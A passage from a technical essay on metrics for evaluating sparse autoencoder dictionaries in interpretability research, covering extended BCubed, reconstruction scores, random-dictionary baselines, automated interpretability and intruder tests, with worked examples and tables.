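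The reference list is another problem. Every document in the clustering experiments had a category, but a list of concepts for a language model covers only a small part of what the model represents. *SynthSAEBench* has a complete list only because its data are artificial. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar gap for image models, where synthetic scenes have known concepts but lack visual richness. The distinctions in the list may also differ from those in the SAE. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), clusters based on latents failed to match human labels for sentiment and emotion. One possible reason is that an SAE with many latents for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness more sharply than sadness from surprise.

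The evidence that people accept the constraints comes from eight volunteers reading news headlines, and nobody has repeated the test with latents. This limited evidence matters less for homogeneity and completeness, which follow almost directly from the idea of one latent per concept. The other two constraints depend more on intuition, so failing them is weaker evidence against a metric.

### Extended BCubed

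Plain BCubed assumes one cluster and one category per item. Amigó and colleagues adapted it to overlapping clusters by counting how many each pair of items has in common. For two tokens, let *s* be the number of latents active on both and *t* the number of concepts present in both. In a perfect dictionary *s* = *t* for every pair. They define

$$\text{multiplicity precision} = \frac{\min(s,t)}{s} \qquad \text{multiplicity recall} = \frac{\min(s,t)}{t}$$

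Multiplicity precision is below 1 when two tokens share more latents than concepts, and multiplicity recall is below 1 when they share fewer. A token's precision is its average multiplicity precision with the tokens that share at least one latent with it. Its recall is its average multiplicity recall with the tokens that share at least one concept with it. Both averages include the token itself. The dictionary's precision and recall are the averages over all tokens. They equal the plain BCubed scores if every token has exactly one latent and one concept.

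Interpretability researchers already use the count *s* for a different purpose. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) treats two snippets of text as similar if each token in one shares many active latents with some token in the other. This comparison does not use *t* because it needs no list of concepts.

Suppose the evaluation data consist of eight tokens, four with concept A and four with concept B. The table gives the scores of several dictionaries.

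| Dictionary | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent active on all eight tokens | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One clean latent for each concept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| As above, with A's latent split in half | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| As above, with A's latent duplicated instead | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| As above, with A's latent missing instead | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With the mixed latent, each token shares a latent with all eight tokens but a concept with only four, so its precision is 4/8. If A's latent is split, each A token shares a latent with only two of the four A tokens. Recall is then 0.5 for the A tokens and 1 for the B tokens, so average recall is 0.75. If A's latent is duplicated instead, any two A tokens share two latents but only one concept. Their precision is 0.5, and average precision across all tokens is 0.75. A third copy would lower it to 0.67.

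The last row needs a convention that clustering doesn't, because no latent is active on the A tokens and their precision would be an average over nothing. The table leaves these tokens out of the precision average, so the missing concept lowers only recall.

Extended BCubed thus detects duplicates and missing concepts, which the four constraints do not cover. But the F measure is the same for the split and the duplicate, so we need both precision and recall to tell which fault a dictionary has.

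### The cheat system

Allowing items to be in several clusters also allows a new kind of cheating. Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine (2007), in *The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation*, describe a competition in which programs received about 100 web pages mentioning a name and had to group them by person. A page could mention several people with the same name and so belong to several groups. The organisers ranked the sixteen teams by the F measure of purity and inverse purity.

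Paul Kalmar then proposed a cheat that puts all the pages into one big group and also puts each page into a group of its own. For the name John Smith, this would mean that every page mentions the same man and also a second John Smith who appears on no other page. The big group guarantees an inverse purity of 1. It has low purity by itself (0.29 in the competition), but the single-page groups are perfectly pure, and the cheat's purity of 0.64 is about halfway between the two. Amigó and colleagues ranked it alongside fifteen real systems:

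| Metric | Cheat's score | Rank out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.64 | 5 |
| Inverse purity | 1.00 | 1 |
| F of purity and inverse purity | 0.78 | 2 |
| Extended BCubed precision | 0.17 | 16 |
| Extended BCubed recall | 0.99 | 1 |
| F of extended BCubed | 0.24 | 16 |

The organisers had already conceded in their 2007 report that purity and inverse purity "do not behave well when multiple classification is allowed". For the next competition they ranked entries by BCubed instead, as Artiles told participants in *Table of results of the clustering task* (2008).

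The corresponding dictionary has one latent that is always active and one latent for each token. Real dictionaries can contain latents similar to both kinds. The "short" latent is active on a single word. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that many latents were active extremely often in an SAE with 2,048 latents and 512 active at a time. These latents made the dictionary easier to explain, according to an automatic method.

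In the eight-token example, the always-on latent has a purity of 0.5 and each of the eight single-token latents has a purity of 1, so mean purity is 8.5/9, or 0.94. In extended BCubed, each token scores 1/2 when paired with itself, because it shares two latents but only one concept. It scores 1 with each of the three other tokens that share one latent and one concept with it, and 0 with each of the four that share one latent but no concept. Its precision is the average of these eight scores, 3.5/8, or 0.44. Adding the single-token latents to the always-on latent therefore raises mean purity from 0.5 to 0.94 but lowers extended BCubed precision from 0.5 to 0.44.

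That penalty is small and shrinks as the number of tokens per concept, *m*, grows. The cheat's precision is 1/2 − 1/(4*m*), or 0.4975 when *m* is 100. Extended BCubed resists the cheat mainly because it averages over tokens, so many pure but useless latents can't outweigh the bad one.

The penalty also comes entirely from pairing each token with itself. If we left each token out of its own count, as van Heusden and colleagues do in plain BCubed, the always-on latent would have a precision of 3/7 with or without the single-token latents, so the metric could no longer detect them.

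Other versions of BCubed for overlapping clusters don't prevent the cheat. In a 2010 competition on names in Chinese news, Chen, Jin and colleagues scored each document in every cluster by the share of the cluster that belonged to the document's best-matching category (*The Chinese Persons Name Disambiguation Evaluation*). Under this formula, the cheat had an F measure of 82 out of 100 and beat four of the eleven submissions in the results. In the eight-token example, adding the single-token latents raises this version of precision from 0.5 to 0.75, because eight memberships score 0.5 and another eight score 1. The formula also has no penalty for duplicating a latent.

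### Unlisted concepts and dense latents

Extended BCubed works best when the reference list is complete. In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) used it to score a program that groups nouns by the concepts they can express. For example, "trial" should be in one group for the legal process and in another with "test". Their reference came from a corpus in which annotators had linked each occurrence of 1,560 nouns to an entry in WordNet, a lexical database, for a total of 3,855 concepts. Their best method had an F measure above 0.60. If two nouns shared a group but no concept in this corpus, the program had probably made a mistake.

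With an SAE, low precision may only mean that a latent's concept is not on the list. Suppose the eight-token dictionary has its two clean latents and a third for capitalised words, which is active on two A tokens and two B tokens. If "capitalised" is on the list, precision is 1. If it isn't, each capitalised token scores 1/2 with itself and with the other capitalised token of its concept, 1 with each of the two remaining tokens of its concept, and 0 with each of the two capitalised tokens of the other concept. These six scores average 3/6. The four uncapitalised tokens each have a precision of 1, so the average over all eight tokens is 0.75, the same as for a useless duplicate.

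The effect would be much larger in a real dictionary. Two tokens that share fifty latents and one listed concept have a multiplicity precision of 1/50, however good the other latents are. Researchers could score only the latents that match listed concepts, but they would then learn nothing about the rest of the dictionary. Recall doesn't have this problem, because extra latents never lower it.

Very dense latents cause a different failure. Suppose one dictionary has two latents that are both active on all eight tokens, and a second dictionary keeps one of them but replaces the other with clean latents for A and B. Homogeneity requires the second dictionary to score higher. In both dictionaries, two tokens with the same concept share two latents, which gives the pair a precision of 1/2. Tokens with different concepts share at least one latent but no concept, which gives 0. Both dictionaries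 therefore have a precision of (4 × 1/2)/8 = 0.25 and a recall of 1, and this tie means extended BCubed violates homogeneity. The always-on latent already connects every pair of tokens, so removing a second wrong connection doesn't change the score. If the concept list included a concept present in all eight tokens, precision would be 0.75 for the first dictionary and 1 for the second. Amigó and colleagues claim the four constraints only for clusters that don't overlap, and say that overlapping clusters need a new set.

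### Perfect scores for imperfect dictionaries

Amigó and colleagues also point out that extended BCubed can give a perfect score to the wrong clusters. For an example with three tokens, let the concepts be {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and let the dictionary be the cheat, with latents active on {1, 2, 3}, {1}, {2} and {3}. Any two different tokens share one latent and one concept, and each token has two latents and two concepts. Since *s* equals *t* in every case, precision and recall are both 1, although no latent matches any concept. The metric compares only the counts and does not check whether the shared latent corresponds to the shared concept.

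They consider this risk negligible in practice, since constructing such a case requires knowing the right answer in advance. They also show that it can't happen when the clusters form a hierarchy. A bad dictionary is unlikely to get a perfect score, because the counts would have to agree for every pair of tokens, but the counts for a single pair can easily agree by accident. For example, if "March" and "April" share the listed concept "month" and the only latent they share is the one for capitalised words, extended BCubed counts that latent as correct.

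*CICE-BCubed* (Rosales-Méndez and Ramírez-Cruz, 2013) proposes to fix this with a fifth condition, that only a clustering identical to the reference may have the maximum score. To meet it, the paper multiplies the score for each pair of items by a factor that depends on how well the clusters match the categories. For precision, the factor is the average similarity between each cluster that contains both items and the category most similar to that cluster. The similarity of two sets is their Jaccard index, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. Recall uses the same factor with clusters and categories exchanged. In the three-token example, precision falls from 1 to 0.64 and recall falls from 1 to 0.67.

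They state that the new metric still satisfies the original four constraints. It ranks the four example pairs from clustering correctly, but the printed formula can violate homogeneity. Suppose concept A has 4 tokens and concept B has 100. One latent is active on one A token and three B tokens, and two clean latents cover the rest. The mixed latent is most similar to A, with a Jaccard index of 1/7. The precision of its four tokens sums to 1/4 + 3 × 3/4 = 2.5 before multiplying by the Jaccard index, and to 2.5/7, or 0.357, after. If we split the latent by concept, the A token scores 1/4 and each B token scores 3/100, for a total of 0.34. Recall doesn't change, so the split dictionary scores slightly lower, although homogeneity requires it to score higher.

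The formula may not be quite what they intended. In the text, they describe matching a cluster only with categories that contain both items. Under that rule, the sum in this example would rise from 0.10 to 0.34, as homogeneity requires. Their metric is also slow. Its worst-case running time grows as *n*³ log *n* for *n* items, compared with *n*² for BCubed, and even *n*² is a lot for a large set of tokens.

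Jurgens and Klapaftis adapted BCubed in another direction, to items that belong to clusters by degrees. This could in principle take account of activation strengths. They replace the count *s* with

$$\sum_k \bigl(1 - |w_k(e) - w_k(e')|\bigr)$$

where *w*ₖ(*e*) is the strength of latent *k* on token *e*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the sum covers every latent that is active on at least one of the two tokens. They replace *t* in the same way and leave out the pairing of an item with itself. If all strengths are 0 or 1, the sum is simply the number of shared latents. With graded strengths, however, a latent that has a strength of 0.1 on one token and is inactive on the other adds 0.9, almost as much as a latent that is fully active on both. SAEs that produce many faint activations would get high counts for latents that their tokens don't share.

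Researchers have proposed other metrics but haven't settled on one. Ramírez-Cruz, who worked on another measure for overlapping clusters, describes the validation of such clusters as still largely an open question. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2019) argues that no earlier measure could handle both overlapping and hierarchical clusters, and proposes one that can. A dictionary that contains latents for "starts with S" and for "short" needs a metric of that kind.

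## Reconstruction and sparsity scores

The scores that researchers report most often need no list of concepts. They measure how closely the reconstruction *x̂* matches the activation *x*, and how many latents it takes. The usual measure of closeness is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average activation. An SAE can usually explain more variance by using more latents per token (a higher L0), so researchers plot explained variance against L0 and prefer the dictionary that explains more at the same L0.

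Neither the reconstruction score nor the sparsity score depends on dead latents, which are never active. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained several SAE designs on synthetic data with 1,024 unrelated features. The designs had similar explained-variance curves, even though the TopK dictionaries contained dead latents and the dictionaries from a new design did not.

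### Splits that cost nothing

Take the completeness pair in which D₂ has one latent for month names, with strength *f* and direction *d*. D₁ has two latents with that same direction. One has strength *f* on January to June and zero elsewhere, and the other has strength *f* on July to December and zero elsewhere. On every token the two strengths add up to *f*, so

$$f_1 d + f_2 d = (f_1 + f_2)\,d = f d$$

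Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction. They also have the same L0, because exactly one of the two latents is active wherever the single latent was. The two dictionaries therefore tie on completeness under explained variance, L0, and any other score that depends only on *x̂* and L0, such as loss recovered. If a dictionary instead has two copies of the month latent, both active at half strength, *x̂* stays the same but L0 rises.

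The scores rank the two dictionaries in the wrong order, instead of tying them, if the two halves of the concept have slightly different directions. Suppose a quarter of all activations are at (1, 0.5), for the early months, another quarter at (1, −0.5), for the late months, and the rest at (0, 0). The best single latent points along (1, 0) and explains 67% of the variance. Two latents, one for each half of the year, explain 100%. L0 is 0.5 in both cases, so the split dictionary scores better, even if the concept list has only the entry "month".

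This holds for any split the encoder can carry out. The two new latents could always copy the old direction, so the lowest achievable error never rises, and L0 doesn't change. Explained variance at a fixed L0 therefore behaves like purity in clustering, which also never falls when a cluster is divided.

Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, for the standard training objective, a sufficiently wide dictionary has an optimal solution with one latent for every data point. Fewer latents are enough only when several points lie on the same ray from the constant offset *b*, since one direction can then represent them all. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. Real activations vary in far more directions than that, so latents can keep splitting as the dictionary gets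 wider.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes a different score, the length of the message needed to communicate the latents' activations. A simple version of this idea breaks the tie. If the month latent is active on 10% of tokens, an efficient code needs 0.47 bits per token to transmit whether it is on. Two latents that are each active on 5% of tokens need 0.57 bits in total when coded separately, so the split dictionary has the longer description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Sparse but Wrong* that this approach is difficult to use in practice because it requires all the SAEs being compared to reconstruct about equally well.

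### When mixing is visible

In the homogeneity pair, D₁ has one latent for Socrates and Los Angeles, and D₂ has a latent for each. Suppose the two concepts are equally common, their directions have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. With the offset fixed at zero, the best direction for the mixed latent lies halfway between them, and the squared error on each token is sin²(θ/2), compared with zero for the separate latents.

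| Angle between the two concepts | Squared error per token with the mixed latent |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 20° | 0.03 |
| 60° | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.50 |

Unrelated concepts usually have nearly perpendicular directions, so mixing them in one feature loses about half of the squared length of their activations. In that case, explained variance satisfies homogeneity because it is lower for a dictionary that mixes the concepts than for one that separates them. The two dictionaries get the same score if the concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, for example if a model represents "warm" and "hot" as 1 and 3 on the same axis.

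The rag-bag pair is a tie when all the concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, because the stray token adds 1 to the total squared error of whichever latent it joins. The clean latent reconstructs its *n* tokens perfectly, and its best direction barely moves when the stray is added, so its error rises from 0 to 1. The noisy latent can capture only one unit of squared length from its *n* perpendicular tokens, with or without the stray, so its error rises from *n* − 1 to *n*.

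These calculations assume that the mixed concepts never occur together. When they do and L0 is too low, a mixed dictionary can have higher explained variance than the correct one. In an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the first of two features is present alone on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The SAE can use only one latent at a time. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.40. Tilting the latent towards the second feature, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, reduces the error to 0.15.

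The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. The trained SAE's latents were mixtures of features, but its squared error was lower, at 2.73 compared with 4.88 for the true features. Anyone choosing from a plot of reconstruction against L0 would have rejected the correct dictionary. This is a reversal, although not on the homogeneity pair itself, whose two concepts have no tokens in common. Such reversals may be common in practice, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is around 200 to 250, and found that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

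To detect an L0 that is too low, they suggest averaging the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This average was lowest at the true L0 in their synthetic tests. The same-direction split raises the average because the two halves have a cosine similarity of 1, but in a dictionary of 32,768 otherwise perpendicular latents, the increase is only about two billionths.

### Frequency and the size-versus-quantity constraint

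Explained variance averages over tokens, so a concept's weight is proportional to its frequency. If the errors in the size-versus-quantity pair were tokens that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, explained variance would order the pair correctly, because one missed token in each of *n* small concepts would lower the score *n* times as much as one missed token in a large concept.

But the errors in that pair are splits. If all tokens of a concept have the same activation, neither split changes the reconstruction, so the result is a tie. More realistically, suppose each token also has a small component of its own, with squared length ε and perpendicular to everything else. The best single latent for *k* tokens of one concept then leaves a total squared error of (*k* − 1)ε. With *n* = 4, the totals are as follows.

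| Dictionary | Large concept | Four small concepts | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4ε | 4ε | 8ε |
| D₂, one token removed from the large concept | 3ε | 4ε | 7ε |
| D₁, all four small concepts split | 4ε | 0 | 4ε |

D₁ is the worst of the three dictionaries but has the lowest error, because it has the most latents and each extra latent removes one ε from the error.

Weighting by frequency also means that a dictionary can leave out most rare concepts without lowering its score much. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues measured this effect in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the source of the earlier synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active on each input, and each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match. In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1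 in 300,000, to roughly imitate the long tail in real models.

When the features had equal frequencies, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. These designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents, though Matryoshka also has nested levels. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as found if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK, which keeps exactly *k* latents on every input, was the exception and recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think the strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative representations.

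When features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features those three recovered were among the most frequent. In the distribution used, the most common tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rest.

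A further test in their appendix gave results more favorable to the metric. On SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and hierarchical, explained variance at an L0 setting of 20 was 0.77 for Matryoshka, 0.80 for BatchTopK, 0.84 for JumpReLU and 0.90 for TopK. The four designs ranked in the same order on feature recovery, measured by average cosine similarity.

### Dictionaries with random parts

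The second half of the study uses real language models, where the true features are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues reasoned that if a metric certifies that an SAE has learned meaningful features, an SAE prevented from learning them should score much lower. They built three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, so training can only adjust when the latents are active and how strongly.
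- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each latent are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these baselines alongside ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta, using 500 million tokens and up to 131,072 latents. The best baseline came close to the fully trained SAE on all four metrics. It scored 0.79 against the SAE's 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing with RAVEL.

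Those comparisons use the best baseline for each metric. The full results are more mixed, as shown by the figures for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (L0 of 160, averaged over three random seeds).

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
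| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout. The fully frozen versions lost a third or more of the explained variance, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

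The soft-frozen decoder, which provides the closest matches, is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can reach 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore put a good deal of real structure into these latents, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that their directions have practically no chance of coinciding with any given feature. Raising the minimum similarity to the start to 0.95 reduces the possible alignment to 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, sparse probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68, so even this much stricter baseline kept most of its score.

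Some of the small gaps also reflect a narrow range of scores. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on sparse probing, but still scored 0.49 on causal editing, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. The causal editing score averages success at changing one attribute with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing can get about 0.5.

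Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They acknowledge that their synthetic features were independent, unlike those of a real network, and that they tested only standard SAEs. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each metric.

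The closest reply is in the 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, which agrees that random dictionaries approach trained ones on several metrics but finds them worse at controlling a model's behaviour on a specific task through a few latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used active latents to match items such as mathematical statements. The trained SAE significantly outperformed a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons.

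### Discrimination is a separate requirement

A metric that gives similar scores to trained and partly random dictionaries discriminates poorly between them, but it doesn't necessarily break any of the four constraints. Each constraint specifies only which of two dictionaries should score higher when they differ by a single repair. Automated interpretability scores the trained SAE higher, but only by 0.90 to 0.87.

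Explained variance has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It separated trained from frozen SAEs in every comparison, and Chanin found that no other metric distinguished SAEs as clearly as squared reconstruction error. In his test of four closely related Matryoshka variants, only seven of 34 metrics detected differences beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. But explained variance at best ties on completeness, and it can reward splitting. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) found a similar contrast with an SAE applied to a model of patients' disease histories. The SAE left 0.2% of the variance unexplained and random directions left 67%, but the random directions did better on some measures of how selectively a latent responds.

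How well a metric discriminates also depends on which dictionaries are compared. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on the activations of trained language models with SAEs trained on the activations of models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar reconstruction scores, because explained variance measures only how well a dictionary fits the activations, whether or not the model that produced them has learned anything.

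## Scores averaged over individual features

Reconstruction scores don't measure what a latent responds to. Another family of scores rates each latent by how consistent or explainable its activations are, then averages the ratings over the dictionary. Mean purity is the simplest, and most of the others behave much like it.

### Mean purity

Purity works for latents as it does for clusters, except that mean purity gives every latent the same weight, whatever its size. For a dictionary with *m* latents that are active at least once, it is

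$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c \frac{|A_j \cap L_c|}{|A_j|}$$

where *L*_c is the set of tokens with concept *c*. *Beyond the Hard Budget* uses this score to compare SAEs trained on image models, with the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, as the concepts. For one model, CLIP, a new training penalty raised mean purity from 0.22 to 0.28. These values look low partly because the classes are narrow. Each SAE has 8,192 latents with 32 active per image, so an average latent is active on about 195 of the 50,000 test images. A class has only 50 test images, so a latent of that size can't have a purity above 0.26. A perfect latent for dogs would score worse than one for a single breed.

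The table shows mean purity for the four example pairs from clustering, treating each cluster as a latent's activation set. In the middle column, both dictionaries also include the same extra latent, which is active on two tokens with different concepts. Scores for D₁, the worse dictionary, come first.

| Constraint | Mean purity | Mean purity with an extra mixed latent | Purity weighted by size |
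|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | 0.83, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.88, 1.00 |
| Completeness | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rag bag | 0.53, 0.60 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| Size versus quantity | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.93 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Mean purity satisfies homogeneity, because replacing a mixed latent with two pure ones always raises the average. Like purity in clustering, it gives equal scores to the two dictionaries compared by the completeness axiom, and to the two compared by size versus quantity, if every latent is pure. If even one latent is mixed, the dictionary that each axiom ranks lower gets the higher score, because splitting a pure latent adds another perfect score to the average and reduces the weight of the mixed one. Real dictionaries always have some impure latents, so splitting will usually raise mean purity.

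The average can also fall when a repair is only partial. Suppose nine latents are pure and a tenth mixes 100 equally common concepts, so the mean score is 0.901. Splitting the tenth into two latents with 50 concepts each lowers the mean to 0.822, because the average now includes two bad latents instead of one.

In the rag-bag pair, if the stray token joins the clean latent, the purities are 4/5 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.525. If it joins the noisy latent, they are 1 and 1/5, with a mean of 0.6. Mean purity therefore satisfies the constraint. In general, the stray lowers the purity of a clean latent of *n* tokens by 1/(*n* + 1), but lowers that of a noisy one by only 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)).

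Weighting each latent by the size of its activation set gives the clustering version of purity, which ties at 5/9. It also prevents the reversals in the middle column, because the two halves of a split latent together count for no more than the whole did. The plain average satisfies the rag-bag constraint but can reward splitting. The weighted average never does, but it is the same wherever the stray goes. BCubed precision is also weighted by size when activation sets don't overlap, but it avoids the tie because it scores every token, not just those in the majority.

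### Writing an explanation and testing it

Automated interpretability uses a language model in place of the labelled concepts that purity needs. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents that aren't dead. For each one, a language model reads excerpts with the activating tokens marked and writes a short description of what they have in common. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), there are 15 excerpts, ten with the latent's strongest activations and five sampled with a bias towards strong ones. The model then receives the description and 14 new, unmarked excerpts, and lists those it predicts will activate the latent. Four of the 14 do activate it, and the other ten are random. The latent's score is the share of the 14 that the model classifies correctly, and the dictionary's score is the plain average over latents.

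A judge that always answered "none" would score 10/14, or 0.71, as long as none of the random excerpts activates the latent. Chanin measured an average of 0.839 for a public SAE on Gemma-2-2B, which is less than halfway from 0.71 to 1. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found a related problem in stored test data from public pipelines, where a small scorer trained without explanations reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. The paper shows that a high score is weak evidence for an explanation unless simpler rules score much lower on the same items, though it doesn't show that published rankings of latents are wrong.

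Whether the metric satisfies homogeneity depends on the explanation. If the description of the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles mentions both, the judge can classify all 14 excerpts correctly, and the mixed latent scores the same as two separate ones. If the description mentions only Socrates, and two of the four activating excerpts are about Los Angeles, the judge misses those two and the score is 12/14, or 0.86. A better explainer therefore makes the metric worse at detecting latents that mix a few concepts.

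On completeness, the metric gives a tie at best. Suppose a latent is active only on January to June, and the model describes it too broadly as "names of months". The ten random excerpts will rarely mention July or any later month, so the mistake will rarely lower the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways to score a description for this kind of weakness. It checked whether each score fell when the description became too narrow or too broad. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1 score and intersection over union. Scoring on a mix of strongly activating and random inputs was among the methods that failed.

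Their example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A score based only on whether the description fits the pictures that activate the neuron is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Intersection over union is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", because it also counts the animals that don't activate the neuron.

Better test items would help. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes "harder negatives", which are excerpts that don't activate the latent being tested but do activate another with a similar decoder direction. For the January-to-June latent, these could include mentions of July, and the description "names of months" would then lose points. But "January to June" would still get full marks, so harder negatives expose only splits that are difficult to describe.

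In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call these incoherent splits. They describe two latents that each look monosemantic alone but are active on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. They argue that no evaluation of single latents can detect splitting, because it is a relation between latents. With their software, researchers instead compare the activating examples of similar latents in pairs before looking at any explanations.

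Published results are consistent with this analysis, though none isolates the effect of splitting. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training penalty that reduces splitting and absorption, and finds no significant change in automated interpretability, measured on 128 latents per SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that the score generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while absorption got worse. The reversal could explain this, but larger dictionaries may also contain cleaner latents.

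Splitting a small share of the latents could affect a comparison. Chanin estimates that comparing two SAEs using a single run of each is reliable only if they differ by at least 0.016 on this metric. With his average of 0.839, splitting 11% of the latents in two would raise the mean by that amount if those latents and their halves all had perfect scores.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that a score based on explanations also depends on how good the explainer is, and that someone may understand a latent without being able to put its meaning into a sentence. They instead show a person or a language model five short texts. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other latent but not this one. The latent's score is how often the evaluator picks out the intruder. Guessing would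 give a score of 20%.

They took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model, and were right 65% of the time. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's ranking of the latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. They also tried a version that needs less compute, which uses a small embedding model to check whether activating texts resemble one another more than they resemble other texts. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

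The intruder test can detect mixing without a list of concepts. Suppose a latent is active equally often on Socrates and Los Angeles, and the evaluator always picks the text that doesn't fit, guessing if there are several. The four activating texts are all about the same concept with probability 1/8, and split two and two with probability 3/8. In both cases the intruder is the only text whose concept no other text shares, so the evaluator finds it. With probability 1/2 they split three and one, so two texts look out of place and the evaluator has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. The expected score is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a separate latent for each concept, so the test satisfies homogeneity.

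A mixed latent will still appear to represent a single concept if its concepts activate it at different strengths, because Paulo and Belrose draw all four activating texts from the same tenth of the latent's range of strengths. If the latent is always strong on Socrates and weak on Los Angeles, for example, the four texts will nearly always be about the same concept. They ran another experiment that could detect this, in which all five texts activate the latent but one does so at a different strength. When the other four were among the strongest and the odd one was among the weakest, a language model found it 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations of the same latent therefore often look different.

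The test also satisfies the rag-bag constraint. A noisy latent with a different concept on every token scores 20% with or without the stray. A clean latent of four tokens drops from 1 to 0.6 when a stray joins it, because four draws from its five texts include the stray 80% of the time, and the evaluator must then guess between two texts. But on completeness the test gives practically a tie. Any four texts about January to June make an unrelated intruder obvious, and with thousands of other latents to draw from, the intruder will almost never come from the one for July to December. As with mean purity, averaging turns the tie into a reversal if other latents score lower.

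### Similarity between activating inputs

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replace the evaluator with a calculation. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) is high if the images that activate a latent resemble one another. A separate image model turns each image into a vector, and *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images *n* and *m*. If *a*ₙ is the latent's strength on image *n*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is the average similarity over pairs of different images, weighted by both strengths:

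$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

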